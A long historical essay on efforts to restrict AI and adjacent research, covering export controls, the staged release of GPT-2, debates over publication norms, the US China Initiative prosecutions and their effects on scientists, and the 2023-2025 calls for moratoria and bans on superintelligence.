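Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as arguing that people can't agree even in hindsight whether cars were good for society, yet Joy wanted them to judge inventions in advance. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More, a philosopher who promoted using technology to transcend human limits, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

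Joy had argued that three sciences should be treated as security threats to humanity, but governments did not accept the claim. In 2003 Congress authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The same law required a study of the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and its use in developing AI.

### De Garis and the advice to keep quiet

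Hugo de Garis, an Australian who built artificial neural networks on specialized chips, expected AI to cause a war. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) predicted brain-like computers within one or two generations and a worldwide political conflict over them. An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, would be a machine far more intelligent than humans. He called the people who wanted to build artilects Cosmists and their opponents Terrans.

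People also discussed the idea on early internet forums. A message to the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists, described the scenario in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. The Cosmists would flee into space to build their machines, the Terrans would pursue them to destroy the work, and the Cosmists would have to arm themselves quickly.

De Garis wrote, "If I were a true Cosmist, I would keep quiet", in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on Kurzweil's website. He spoke out because he thought humanity should have the chance to stop artilects early. But he opposed stopping the work at that time, because he expected about thirty years of useful machines that would clean houses and teach children before the danger arrived. He could see no way to avoid a war that would kill billions.

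By 2008 de Garis was directing a "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University, and he presented *The Artilect War* at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks a person can. Ten years later American prosecutors were charging scientists they accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions. Others at AGI meetings wanted more state attention. Ben Goertzel, one of the conference's founders, hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration striking enough to bring in large sums of money. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a government might instead nationalize or shut down a project that seemed close to success. These remarks came from a few people in a small field and don't show what most AI researchers thought.

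### A rival, a study and a law

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. On 20 July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Less than two months later Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In a less quoted part of the same answer, he said Russia would share its knowledge if it led. People who presented AI as a security threat could now name an adversary, and American analysts, including the Center for a New American Security (2018), a Washington think tank, began to cite the Chinese plan together with Putin's claim about ruling the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) cited both alongside the Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy, which named AI as a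 key technology.

Also in July 2017, Harvard's Belfer Center published a study by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan for the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American spy agencies. They compared AI with four technologies that had changed warfare:

- Nuclear weapons were enormously destructive, but so expensive and conspicuous that states could count them and negotiate over them.
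- Aircraft and rockets also took large industries. The government bought military versions while it promoted and regulated civil aviation.
- Cyber weapons were cheap and hard to detect, and private companies owned most of the networks that needed defending.
- Biotechnology grew up mostly outside the military. States had renounced biological weapons, but peaceful and hostile work used much of the same equipment.

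Allen and Chan expected AI to be hard to manage because it might be very destructive, cheap to use, difficult to monitor and almost inseparable from civilian business. They proposed more money for research, war games, government groups devoted to AI safety and a study of which military uses treaties could restrict. They did not propose licensing laboratories. The Washington Times (2017), by contrast, wrote about robot assassins and driverless car bombs, and highlighted a sentence on AI as "a potentially existential threat to humanity", a hypothesis Allen and Chan had called speculative but plausible.

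In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. Officials had to consider whether foreigners already had the technology and whether controls would work or would hurt American research. In November the Commerce Department asked for comments on a list of candidates that included neural networks, computer vision and natural language processing. A rule that broad would have covered most of the field, and companies and universities objected. The department's first control on AI software, in January 2020, applied only to programs for training neural networks to pick out objects in satellite and aerial images, and published research stayed exempt.

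Congress also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its 2019 interim report focused on China and military power. In the final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They asked for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research by 2026, and wanted the armed forces ready to use AI by 2025. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. This was mostly securitization through spending, which treated the foreign rival as the danger and American developers as a national asset.

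The commissioners did want controls on hardware, because algorithms and data were too widely shared for export rules to contain, while only a few companies, in the Netherlands and Japan, made the machines that print the most advanced chips. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. By then developers were training the largest models on thousands of specialized chips, which gave export officials a scarce input to control. Joy had assumed that the new technologies would have nothing like uranium for governments to control.

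### Researchers begin to restrict themselves

In a 2017 analysis of openness in AI development, Bostrom treated the release of code, scientific results, safety methods, capabilities and goals as separate decisions. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, because ideas would spread faster and more people would benefit from them. He worried about the period just before very advanced AI. For example, a laboratory with a year's lead over its rivals could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If everyone published code and methods, the lead might shrink to a month, and the laboratory would lose the race if it ran the same tests. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and goals more clearly, because it creates less pressure to skip such tests.

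The argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to take precautions. A secretive laboratory could instead use the time to entrench its position, and its secrecy would make this harder for outsiders to notice. Bostrom recognized that openness could also prevent a single group from gaining too much power, and he did not conclude whether openness was good or bad overall.

Misuse by criminals and states was a more immediate problem. After a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, 26 researchers from universities, companies and civil society groups wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). They included Allen of the Belfer study, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The group expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, from personalized fraudulent emails to swarms of small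 drones. It urged policymakers to work with technical researchers, and asked researchers to consider the risk of misuse when choosing what to study.

Brundage and colleagues also asked whether researchers should assess the risks of certain AI papers before publication, as those in biotechnology and computer security did, or whether this was premature for AI. A company could instead keep a model on its own servers and let customers use it remotely, or share sensitive results only with trusted organizations. They doubted that restrictions on code could stop a well-resourced state, which could steal it, but thought that a mix of measures could hinder less capable attackers. They warned companies not to cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that really served commercial interests.

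The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, went further in November 2018, announcing that most of its new results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, its director, explained that insights about safe AI might also help others build powerful AI sooner. He added that researchers think more freely when they don't have to screen every idea for danger or write it up for outsiders, and that publication, unlike secrecy, can't be reversed later.

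Soares accepted that the policy would make it harder for donors and other researchers to judge the work. Admiral Inman of the NSA had faced the same difficulty over cryptography in 1979. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research had gone more slowly than it had hoped, and said it was changing course. Outsiders still can't tell whether MIRI withheld anything dangerous under the policy.

### The staged release of GPT-2

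OpenAI, then a small research company in San Francisco, brought the issue to public attention on 14 February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it, often for several plausible paragraphs. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, fake reviews and spam. It released intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

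Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others complained that outsiders could not check its claims. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he defended publication on the opposite assumption, arguing that they were dangerous and that defenders therefore needed access.

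In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the large model, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. They wanted to show that withholding the weights was futile because any determined attacker could do the same. Their project was good evidence for that claim about attackers with machine-learning skills and some money, but not about ordinary spammers, who could not have trained the model themselves and could now download it.

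When OpenAI released its own full version in November, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that recognized about 95 per cent of the model's output, but it considered that rate too low to rely on without human judgement. The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether the delay was wise. GPT-2, which was crude by later standards and often strayed off topic, may have been too weak to interest criminals, or they may have used it unnoticed.

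In 2020 OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through its own servers. This was close to the central access model in the malicious use report, and it also let the company charge for every query. Volunteers and rival companies trained open-weight models, and in 2022 Meta gave researchers the weights of a model as large as GPT-3.

### When publication helps attackers more

People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this practice suits AI. They proposed weighing how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders.

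How much an attacker gains from published research depends on whether they can use it and whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway. A top laboratory gains little because it could make the discovery itself, and an unskilled criminal gains little from a paper they can't apply. People between these extremes gain the most, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range a "Goldilocks zone". For defenders, it also matters whether a good remedy exists, how many people will look for it and what it costs to put in place everywhere.

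One of their cases is a 2019 fraud in which criminals apparently used software to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The head of a British energy firm thought he was talking to his boss and transferred €220,000. Suppose a laboratory has just found a better way to copy voices and must decide what to release. The percentages below are invented for illustration and give each attacker's chance of being able to use the method.

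| Attacker | If the laboratory publishes nothing | If it publishes a paper | If it releases an easy tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Gang that can hire a programmer | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| Lone swindler | 0% | 5% | 90% |

A paper raises the gang's chance the most, by 50 percentage points, while an easy tool raises the lone swindler's the most, by 90 points. There are probably far more swindlers than intelligence services. The laboratory therefore has to decide separately whether to release the paper, the code and the weights.

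Defenders gain less from the paper, since the first fraud had already alerted them to the danger. A detector might recognize artificial voices, but someone would have to run it on private calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Criminals could also train their software to evade it. A team at the University of Washington had found something similar with Grover, a model that wrote fake news. When they removed the articles their detector caught, it was less accurate on the rest unless they retrained it on many new examples.

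The criminals exploited the fact that people recognize one another by voice, which nobody wants to change. A firm can require staff to call back on a known number before sending money, but millions of firms would have to do the same. A software company, by contrast, can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically. On this reasoning, the laboratory should withhold the tool and consider carefully whether to publish the paper.

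Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not measure actual attacks. They also left out the other benefits of openness, such as speeding up science and letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a paper that is bad for security on their test might still be worth publishing.

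They also reject a common defence of publication, that another group will soon release the same result. Since every author can say this, they ask researchers to consider which decision the whole field should make. A single laboratory can't carry out a decision for the whole field, and AI had grown too large for the kind of review the NSA had run for cryptographers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received more than 6,700 submissions in 2019. The next year its organizers required authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, but by then many had already posted their papers online.

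## 2018 to 2022: the China Initiative and what prosecutions did to scientists

While AI researchers debated what to publish, the US Justice Department began prosecuting scientists over their links to China. In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, hacking and the theft of trade secrets for the benefit of the Chinese state. It covered all the sciences, and only a few of its cases involved AI. Social scientists have since studied in unusual detail what happened to researchers in those years.

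Sessions named universities, along with defence and intelligence agencies, as targets of Chinese espionage. Officials were most suspicious of talent programmes, through which the Chinese government paid scientists abroad to spend part of the year working in China. The best known was the Thousand Talents Plan. American scientists could legally join, but officials feared that they would take unpublished results to China or charge two governments for the same work.

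### The government's case

The thefts were real. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet engine designs from GE Aviation, and he was later sentenced to twenty years in prison. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists 152 publicly reported cases. Of the cases where the people and their aims could be identified, 48 per cent involved commercial technology and 38 per cent military technology. A third involved people who were not Chinese, mostly Americans recruited by Chinese officials.

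The Department of Justice (2020) said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 per cent of trade secret cases had some connection to China. In law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, so the 80 per cent figure shows that China was the usual alleged beneficiary in a small class of cases. A study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, covered everyone charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020, including people accused of stealing for a private company. As MIT Technology Review reported, prosecutors accused just under half of them of stealing secrets to benefit China.

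Some academics had also hidden large payments. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology worth up to $50,000 a month, and in December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal investigators and of tax offences. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to lying on applications for about $4.1 million in federal grants and was sentenced to 37 months in prison. A funding agency has reasons to ask about foreign money even if nobody has stolen anything, because it needs to know whether a scientist has time for the work and whether someone else is already paying for it.

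### From a form to a fraud charge

Most university research is meant for publication, and under Reagan's 1985 directive the government was not supposed to restrict it without classifying it. A professor who shared such research with a Chinese colleague had usually broken no law. Prosecutors could more easily build a case on what the professor had told the agency that funded the work.

Suppose a professor applies for a federal grant and leaves out a part-time post at a Chinese university. The agency could handle this administratively, by asking for a correction, demanding its money back or barring the professor from further grants. A prosecutor could instead argue that the professor obtained the money by deceit, since the agency would not have paid if it had known about the post. Because the application went over the internet, the charge would be wire fraud, which carries up to twenty years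 in prison for each count. If the professor also denied the post to an investigator, the prosecutor could add a charge of making false statements, which carries up to five years, and neither charge requires proof that any secret left the country.

The prosecutor has to show that the professor meant to defraud the agency and that the omission was material, meaning it could have influenced the agency's decision. Both were hard to prove because disclosure rules differed between agencies and changed over time. Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was the first professor charged under the programme, in 2019. A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022, but the judge threw out three because Tao had done the research the agencies paid for and had not obtained money through the alleged fraud. In 2024 an appeals court reversed the fourth because prosecutors had not shown that his false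 statement on a university form could have affected a federal funding decision.

Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, argue that prosecutors were turning employment disputes into crimes and had started doing so before 2018. In 2015 prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with wire fraud, alleging that he had shared the design of a device called a pocket heater with colleagues in China. They dropped the case after other physicists explained that his emails concerned a different device.

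### What the case record contains

The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the China Initiative, so reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled their own database, published in December 2021. As they explained in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021), they began with the department's press releases, found the court records and compared the two. They also added cases that officials had linked to the programme but left off its web page, including the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. After the reporters asked for comment, the department removed 17 cases from the page.

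| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases | 77 |
| Defendants, including companies | More than 150 |
| Cases with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act | 19 (25 per cent) |
| Cases about "research integrity", such as undisclosed foreign ties | 23 (30 per cent) |
| Individual defendants of Chinese heritage | 130 of 148 (88 per cent) |
| Defendants convicted by late 2021 | About a quarter |

Many of the three in four cases that had not ended in conviction were still open, some because the defendants were in China and out of reach. But the research integrity cases went badly for prosecutors. In July 2021 they dropped charges against five Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties on visa applications. One of them, Kaikai Zhao, was studying machine learning at Indiana University.

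The share of Chinese defendants also does not prove bias by itself, because a programme aimed at the Chinese government will naturally investigate many people with ties to China. The Committee of 100 study is more informative because it also looked at outcomes. It found that prosecutors used the Economic Espionage Act disproportionately against people of Chinese heritage, yet convicted a significantly smaller share of them. This suggests prosecutors were charging them on weaker evidence, although differences between the cases could also contribute. Andrew Kim, who wrote the study, dated the rise in the share of Chinese defendants to well before 2018 in an earlier article, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*. Judging by defendants' names, Kim found that people of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of those charged under the Act from 1997 to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards.

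### The case of Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, was a nanotechnology professor at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. In March 2018 a local FBI agent began to look into him after reading machine translations of online material that suggested a link to the Thousand Talents Plan. Agents visited Hu and later asked him to report on a conference in China, but he declined. They then followed him and his son, a student at the university, for nearly two years. At the trial, the local agent admitted passing on false information that Hu worked for the Chinese military. That information had helped to put Hu on the federal no-fly list.

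The agents found no espionage, so the case shifted to two grants from NASA, the US space agency. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from funding joint work with China or Chinese-owned companies. Hu had a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. He had mentioned the post in some papers and emails but left it off a disclosure form at his US university, whose staff had told NASA that the projects complied with the law. Prosecutors argued that Hu had tricked the university into giving a false assurance.

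Agents arrested Hu in February 2020, and prosecutors charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. The university suspended him and later dismissed him. In June 2021 the jury could not agree on a verdict, and prosecutors announced that they would retry him, but the judge acquitted him of all charges that September. Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance* reported the judge's conclusion that Hu had faced a confusing set of rules about his work in China. NASA had received the research it paid for, and the judge saw no evidence that Hu had meant to cheat the agency. The university offered him his job back, and he returned in 2022, four years after the investigation began.

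### Gang Chen and the end of the programme

Agents arrested Gang Chen at his home on 14 January 2021, in front of his wife and daughter (Tong, 2025, *‘It Won’t Take Long Until It’s My Turn’*). Prosecutors accused Chen, a naturalized American citizen, of hiding his Chinese connections in a grant application to the Energy Department and failing to report a foreign bank account. According to The Wire China, a news magazine, the government presented such omissions as part of China's large-scale theft of American technology. Chen's colleagues protested at once. MIT's president explained that much of the Chinese money prosecutors attributed to Chen was for a partnership between MIT and a university in Shenzhen.

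Chen's case never reached trial. Energy Department officials told prosecutors that the application had not required him to list the connections in question, and that they would have funded him anyway. Prosecutors could no longer argue that his omissions were material, and they dropped all charges in January 2022, after 371 days. MIT had kept him employed and paid for his defence, support that most accused researchers could not count on.

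On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative. In the speech announcing the decision, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that China's espionage was still a grave danger, but that grouping cases under one country's name had created "a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard in cases against people with ties to China. Losing their trust could itself harm security, he said, because the Chinese government targeted them too. He moved the work into a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

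Olsen's speech about his review of the programme contains no finding on whether race influenced particular investigations, though defenders of the programme cite the review as having cleared it of racial motives. He said he believed the department's actions "have been driven by genuine national security concerns", but he described the review as forward-looking, and its main question was whether the programme still served the department's needs.

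Olsen also changed how the department handled academic cases. His division would supervise them and consider the evidence of intent and materiality, and the connection to national or economic security, before choosing criminal charges over civil or administrative remedies. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would be less likely to face prosecution. These rules addressed the main weaknesses in the Hu and Chen cases, but scientists could not enforce them in court because they were internal policy.

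### Fear among scientists

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) draws on an online survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American institutions, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 61 per cent had considered leaving the United States, and 65 per cent worried about working with colleagues in China. Among those who held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Fifty-one per cent felt unsafe as academic researchers and another 21 per cent were unsure, which newspapers widely reported as 72 per cent not feeling safe.

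The survey's best evidence that enforcement played a part comes from the reasons respondents gave. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that 67 per cent cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers as a reason for feeling unsafe, and 65 per cent cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had increased during the pandemic. Of the 445 scientists who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Avoiding grants out of this fear is a chilling effect in the strict sense, because applying for one is lawful.

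The percentages probably overstate how common these fears were. Xie and colleagues did not use a random sample or know the response rate, and they acknowledged that frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. The survey also ran during the weeks when Lieber was convicted and the charges against Chen were dropped, and the subject was constantly in the news. In an earlier survey led by the University of Arizona, about half of the scientists of Chinese descent feared government surveillance, compared with about 12 per cent of the other scientists. Times Higher Education reported that 42 per cent said the crackdown had affected their plans to stay. Both surveys were imperfect, but their similar results suggest that the fear was not just a product of one sample.

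### Departures from the United States

To count actual departures, Xie and colleagues looked for scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from a foreign one. They found 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021. The annual number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

Departures increased by 75 per cent after the programme began, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. If that figure compares 2021 with 2018, annual growth in departures rose from about 7 per cent before the programme to about 20 per cent during it. Prosecutions may have contributed to the acceleration, but moves to China were already increasing before 2018. China was spending more on science and offering good salaries and prestige. The pandemic brought travel bans, visa problems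 and hostility, and there were also more Chinese scientists in America who could leave. Publication records show where people moved but not why, so they can't show how many left because of the programme.

Chinese scientists kept joining computer science, the field closest to AI. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counts 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom had entered American academia after 2018. The study attributes the small share of older professors to damage from US–China tensions, but the growth rate it reports is a simpler explanation. A group that grows by 10 per cent a year almost doubles in seven years, so about half its members will be newcomers even if nobody leaves. The figures show that universities kept hiring, but they don't show how many established professors those universities lost.

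### Funding, collaboration and output

The NIH, which funds medical research, began its own inquiries in August 2018, when its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions had come under investigation, and about 90 per cent of the disclosed cases involved China. Most cases never led to criminal charges, but some scientists lost grants or jobs.

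*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect on research by comparing 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. The first group was already more productive, so it measured how the gap between the groups changed after 2018, on the assumption that the gap would have stayed about the same if nothing had affected scientists with Chinese partners in particular. The first group's output of biomedical papers fell by 2.1 per cent relative to the second group's, and citations of those papers fell by about 10 per cent.

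This design removes the effects of anything that hit both groups equally, including most pandemic disruption, but not the effects of China's border closures and lockdowns, which would have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more. Jia and colleagues answer that the gap began to narrow in 2019, before the pandemic, and that the decline was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese collaboration. The timing is more convincing for the number of papers than for citations, since papers from 2019 were still being cited during the pandemic.

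Twelve scientists interviewed for the study described lost grants, fewer students from China and a reluctance to start new projects with Chinese colleagues. The China Initiative began less than three months after the NIH inquiries, so annual publication data cannot separate the effect of fearing prison from the effect of fearing the loss of a grant. The study is therefore evidence about investigations in general, not about prosecutions alone.

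A broader study found a larger effect on funding. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After 2018 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the second. The data cover only grants awarded, so the shortfall could be due to agencies turning scientists down or to scientists no longer applying, as many in the survey said they intended.

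Scientists with Chinese partners also changed subjects more often. Li and colleagues mention Gang Chen, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Those who switched lost less funding on average, but switching gave no measurable protection to scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In politically sensitive fields such as digital hardware, switching was associated with even larger losses. Li and colleagues attribute these changes to US–China tensions as a whole, which also included a trade war, visa restrictions and new export controls.

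Together, the studies make it likely that government scrutiny harmed lawful research, although none of them isolates the effect of criminal charges. They also leave out any benefit from the programme's deterrence of theft, which nobody has measured. In 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on politics in health research.

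### Attempts to bring it back

Some Republicans in Congress thought Olsen had abandoned a useful programme. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2024), an advocacy group, campaigned against attempts in the House of Representatives to reinstate it through spending legislation. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for a separate bill to create a similar "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not pass it.

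Supporters of the China Initiative still regard insiders as a serious danger. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, accepts that the movement of talent is legitimate and often helps innovation, but argues that China uses it as part of an elaborate system of espionage. Prosecutions over theft from AI companies, which began in 2024, gave supporters new examples. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to advance a spending package with a report directing the Justice Department to restore the initiative's policies. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026, after 82 groups had supported a letter against it.

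Some defence lawyers say that the China Initiative has returned in practice, though not in name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who represented Gang Chen, told a meeting of the Asian American Scholar Forum in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports that Fisher described a sharp rise in scrutiny of researchers with links to China, mostly without criminal charges so far, and a shift towards civil enforcement. Because Fisher sees the cases of people who hire lawyers, he learns of investigations early but does not know how many there are. The reporters who built the 2021 database could use indictments and press releases, but an investigation that ends without charges usually leaves neither.

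## 2023 to 2025: the arguments for and against policing AI development

Prosecutors in the China Initiative cases accused scientists of hiding foreign ties, but they never argued that the research itself should be illegal. In 2023 some prominent AI researchers began to make that argument about part of their own field. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, on 14 March. About two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

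No major developer paused. In May, though, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. Bill Joy had called for scientists to give up whole lines of research in 2000, when nobody could build the machines he feared. By 2023, people who had helped create the technology were giving the warnings. Some researchers now wanted the state to decide what anyone could build, whereas the debate over GPT-2 had been about what researchers should choose to publish.

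### Yudkowsky's essay and how the press reported it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. His own proposal appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023, under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Training produces huge arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret, so developers can't check whether a model cares about people. Yudkowsky expected that a system much smarter than humans, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone on Earth. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this failure to try again. He thought solving the problem could take thirty years or more.

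He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

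Press accounts of this passage varied in accuracy. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued the research. He had not proposed nuclear strikes. Two days after the essay appeared, he explained that he meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate after others had hit its data centre with conventional weapons. Futurism, a technology news site, described his solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", which left out the treaty and the governments. A trade press article, Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, was more accurate and quoted the passage at length.

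VICE's mistake about nuclear strikes doesn't affect its main objection, that either China or the United States would go to war over an airstrike on its territory. Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Whether that ranking makes sense depends heavily on how likely extinction is. In a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), one commenter found the plan consistent for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20 per cent.

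Another commenter pointed out that the strikes would go beyond enforcing the treaty, because they would hit countries that had never accepted it. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The attack destroyed the reactor, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in a 2011 study that it pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons programme.

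Some critics accused Yudkowsky of inciting private violence. He answered in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that people can predict and avoid a state's force by learning its rules, as taxpayers do, but can't do so with a lone attacker. He also argued that private violence would not work, because if someone ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed and its researchers would find other jobs.

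This second argument also applies to much ordinary law enforcement. A prosecutor who shut down one developer would leave the same chips and researchers available to others. Yudkowsky thinks shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of lives. A court case against one company may still compensate victims or prevent smaller harms, but he would not expect it to affect the danger that worries him most.

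### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom had already given a general argument for policing dangerous technology in his "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" of 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since people can't uninvent things. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

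His best-known example is "easy nukes". Physicists in the 1930s could not have been sure that an atomic bomb would need scarce material and a large industry. Suppose they had found that anyone could release the same energy with some metal, glass and a battery. In a world of eight billion people, if one in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 potential bombers. Deterrence would fail because some of them would not mind dying.

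Bostrom thought the world was badly placed to survive such a discovery because it was in a "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no authority can reliably stop states, and people have such varied motives that some will do almost anything. He hypothesized that, at some level of technology, this condition makes the devastation of civilization almost certain. He considered the most general remedies to be much stronger preventive policing within countries and much stronger global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to suspicious behaviour.

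Bostrom did not claim to know that the urn contained a black ball, and he warned that a panopticon could itself help a tyrant. Unlike easy nukes, a frontier AI model in 2023 took thousands of specialized chips and tens of millions of dollars or more to train, so a government worried about developers had to watch a few companies, not the whole population. The panopticon would become more relevant if training became cheap, or if an open-weight model gave small groups the means to kill on a large scale. In the second case, the police would mainly be looking for people who misuse AI.

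### From a statement to a draft treaty

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal. The first had asked for a pause, but this one called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, including Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement didn't specify an enforcement body, penalty or technical threshold, so people who disagreed about these could still support it.

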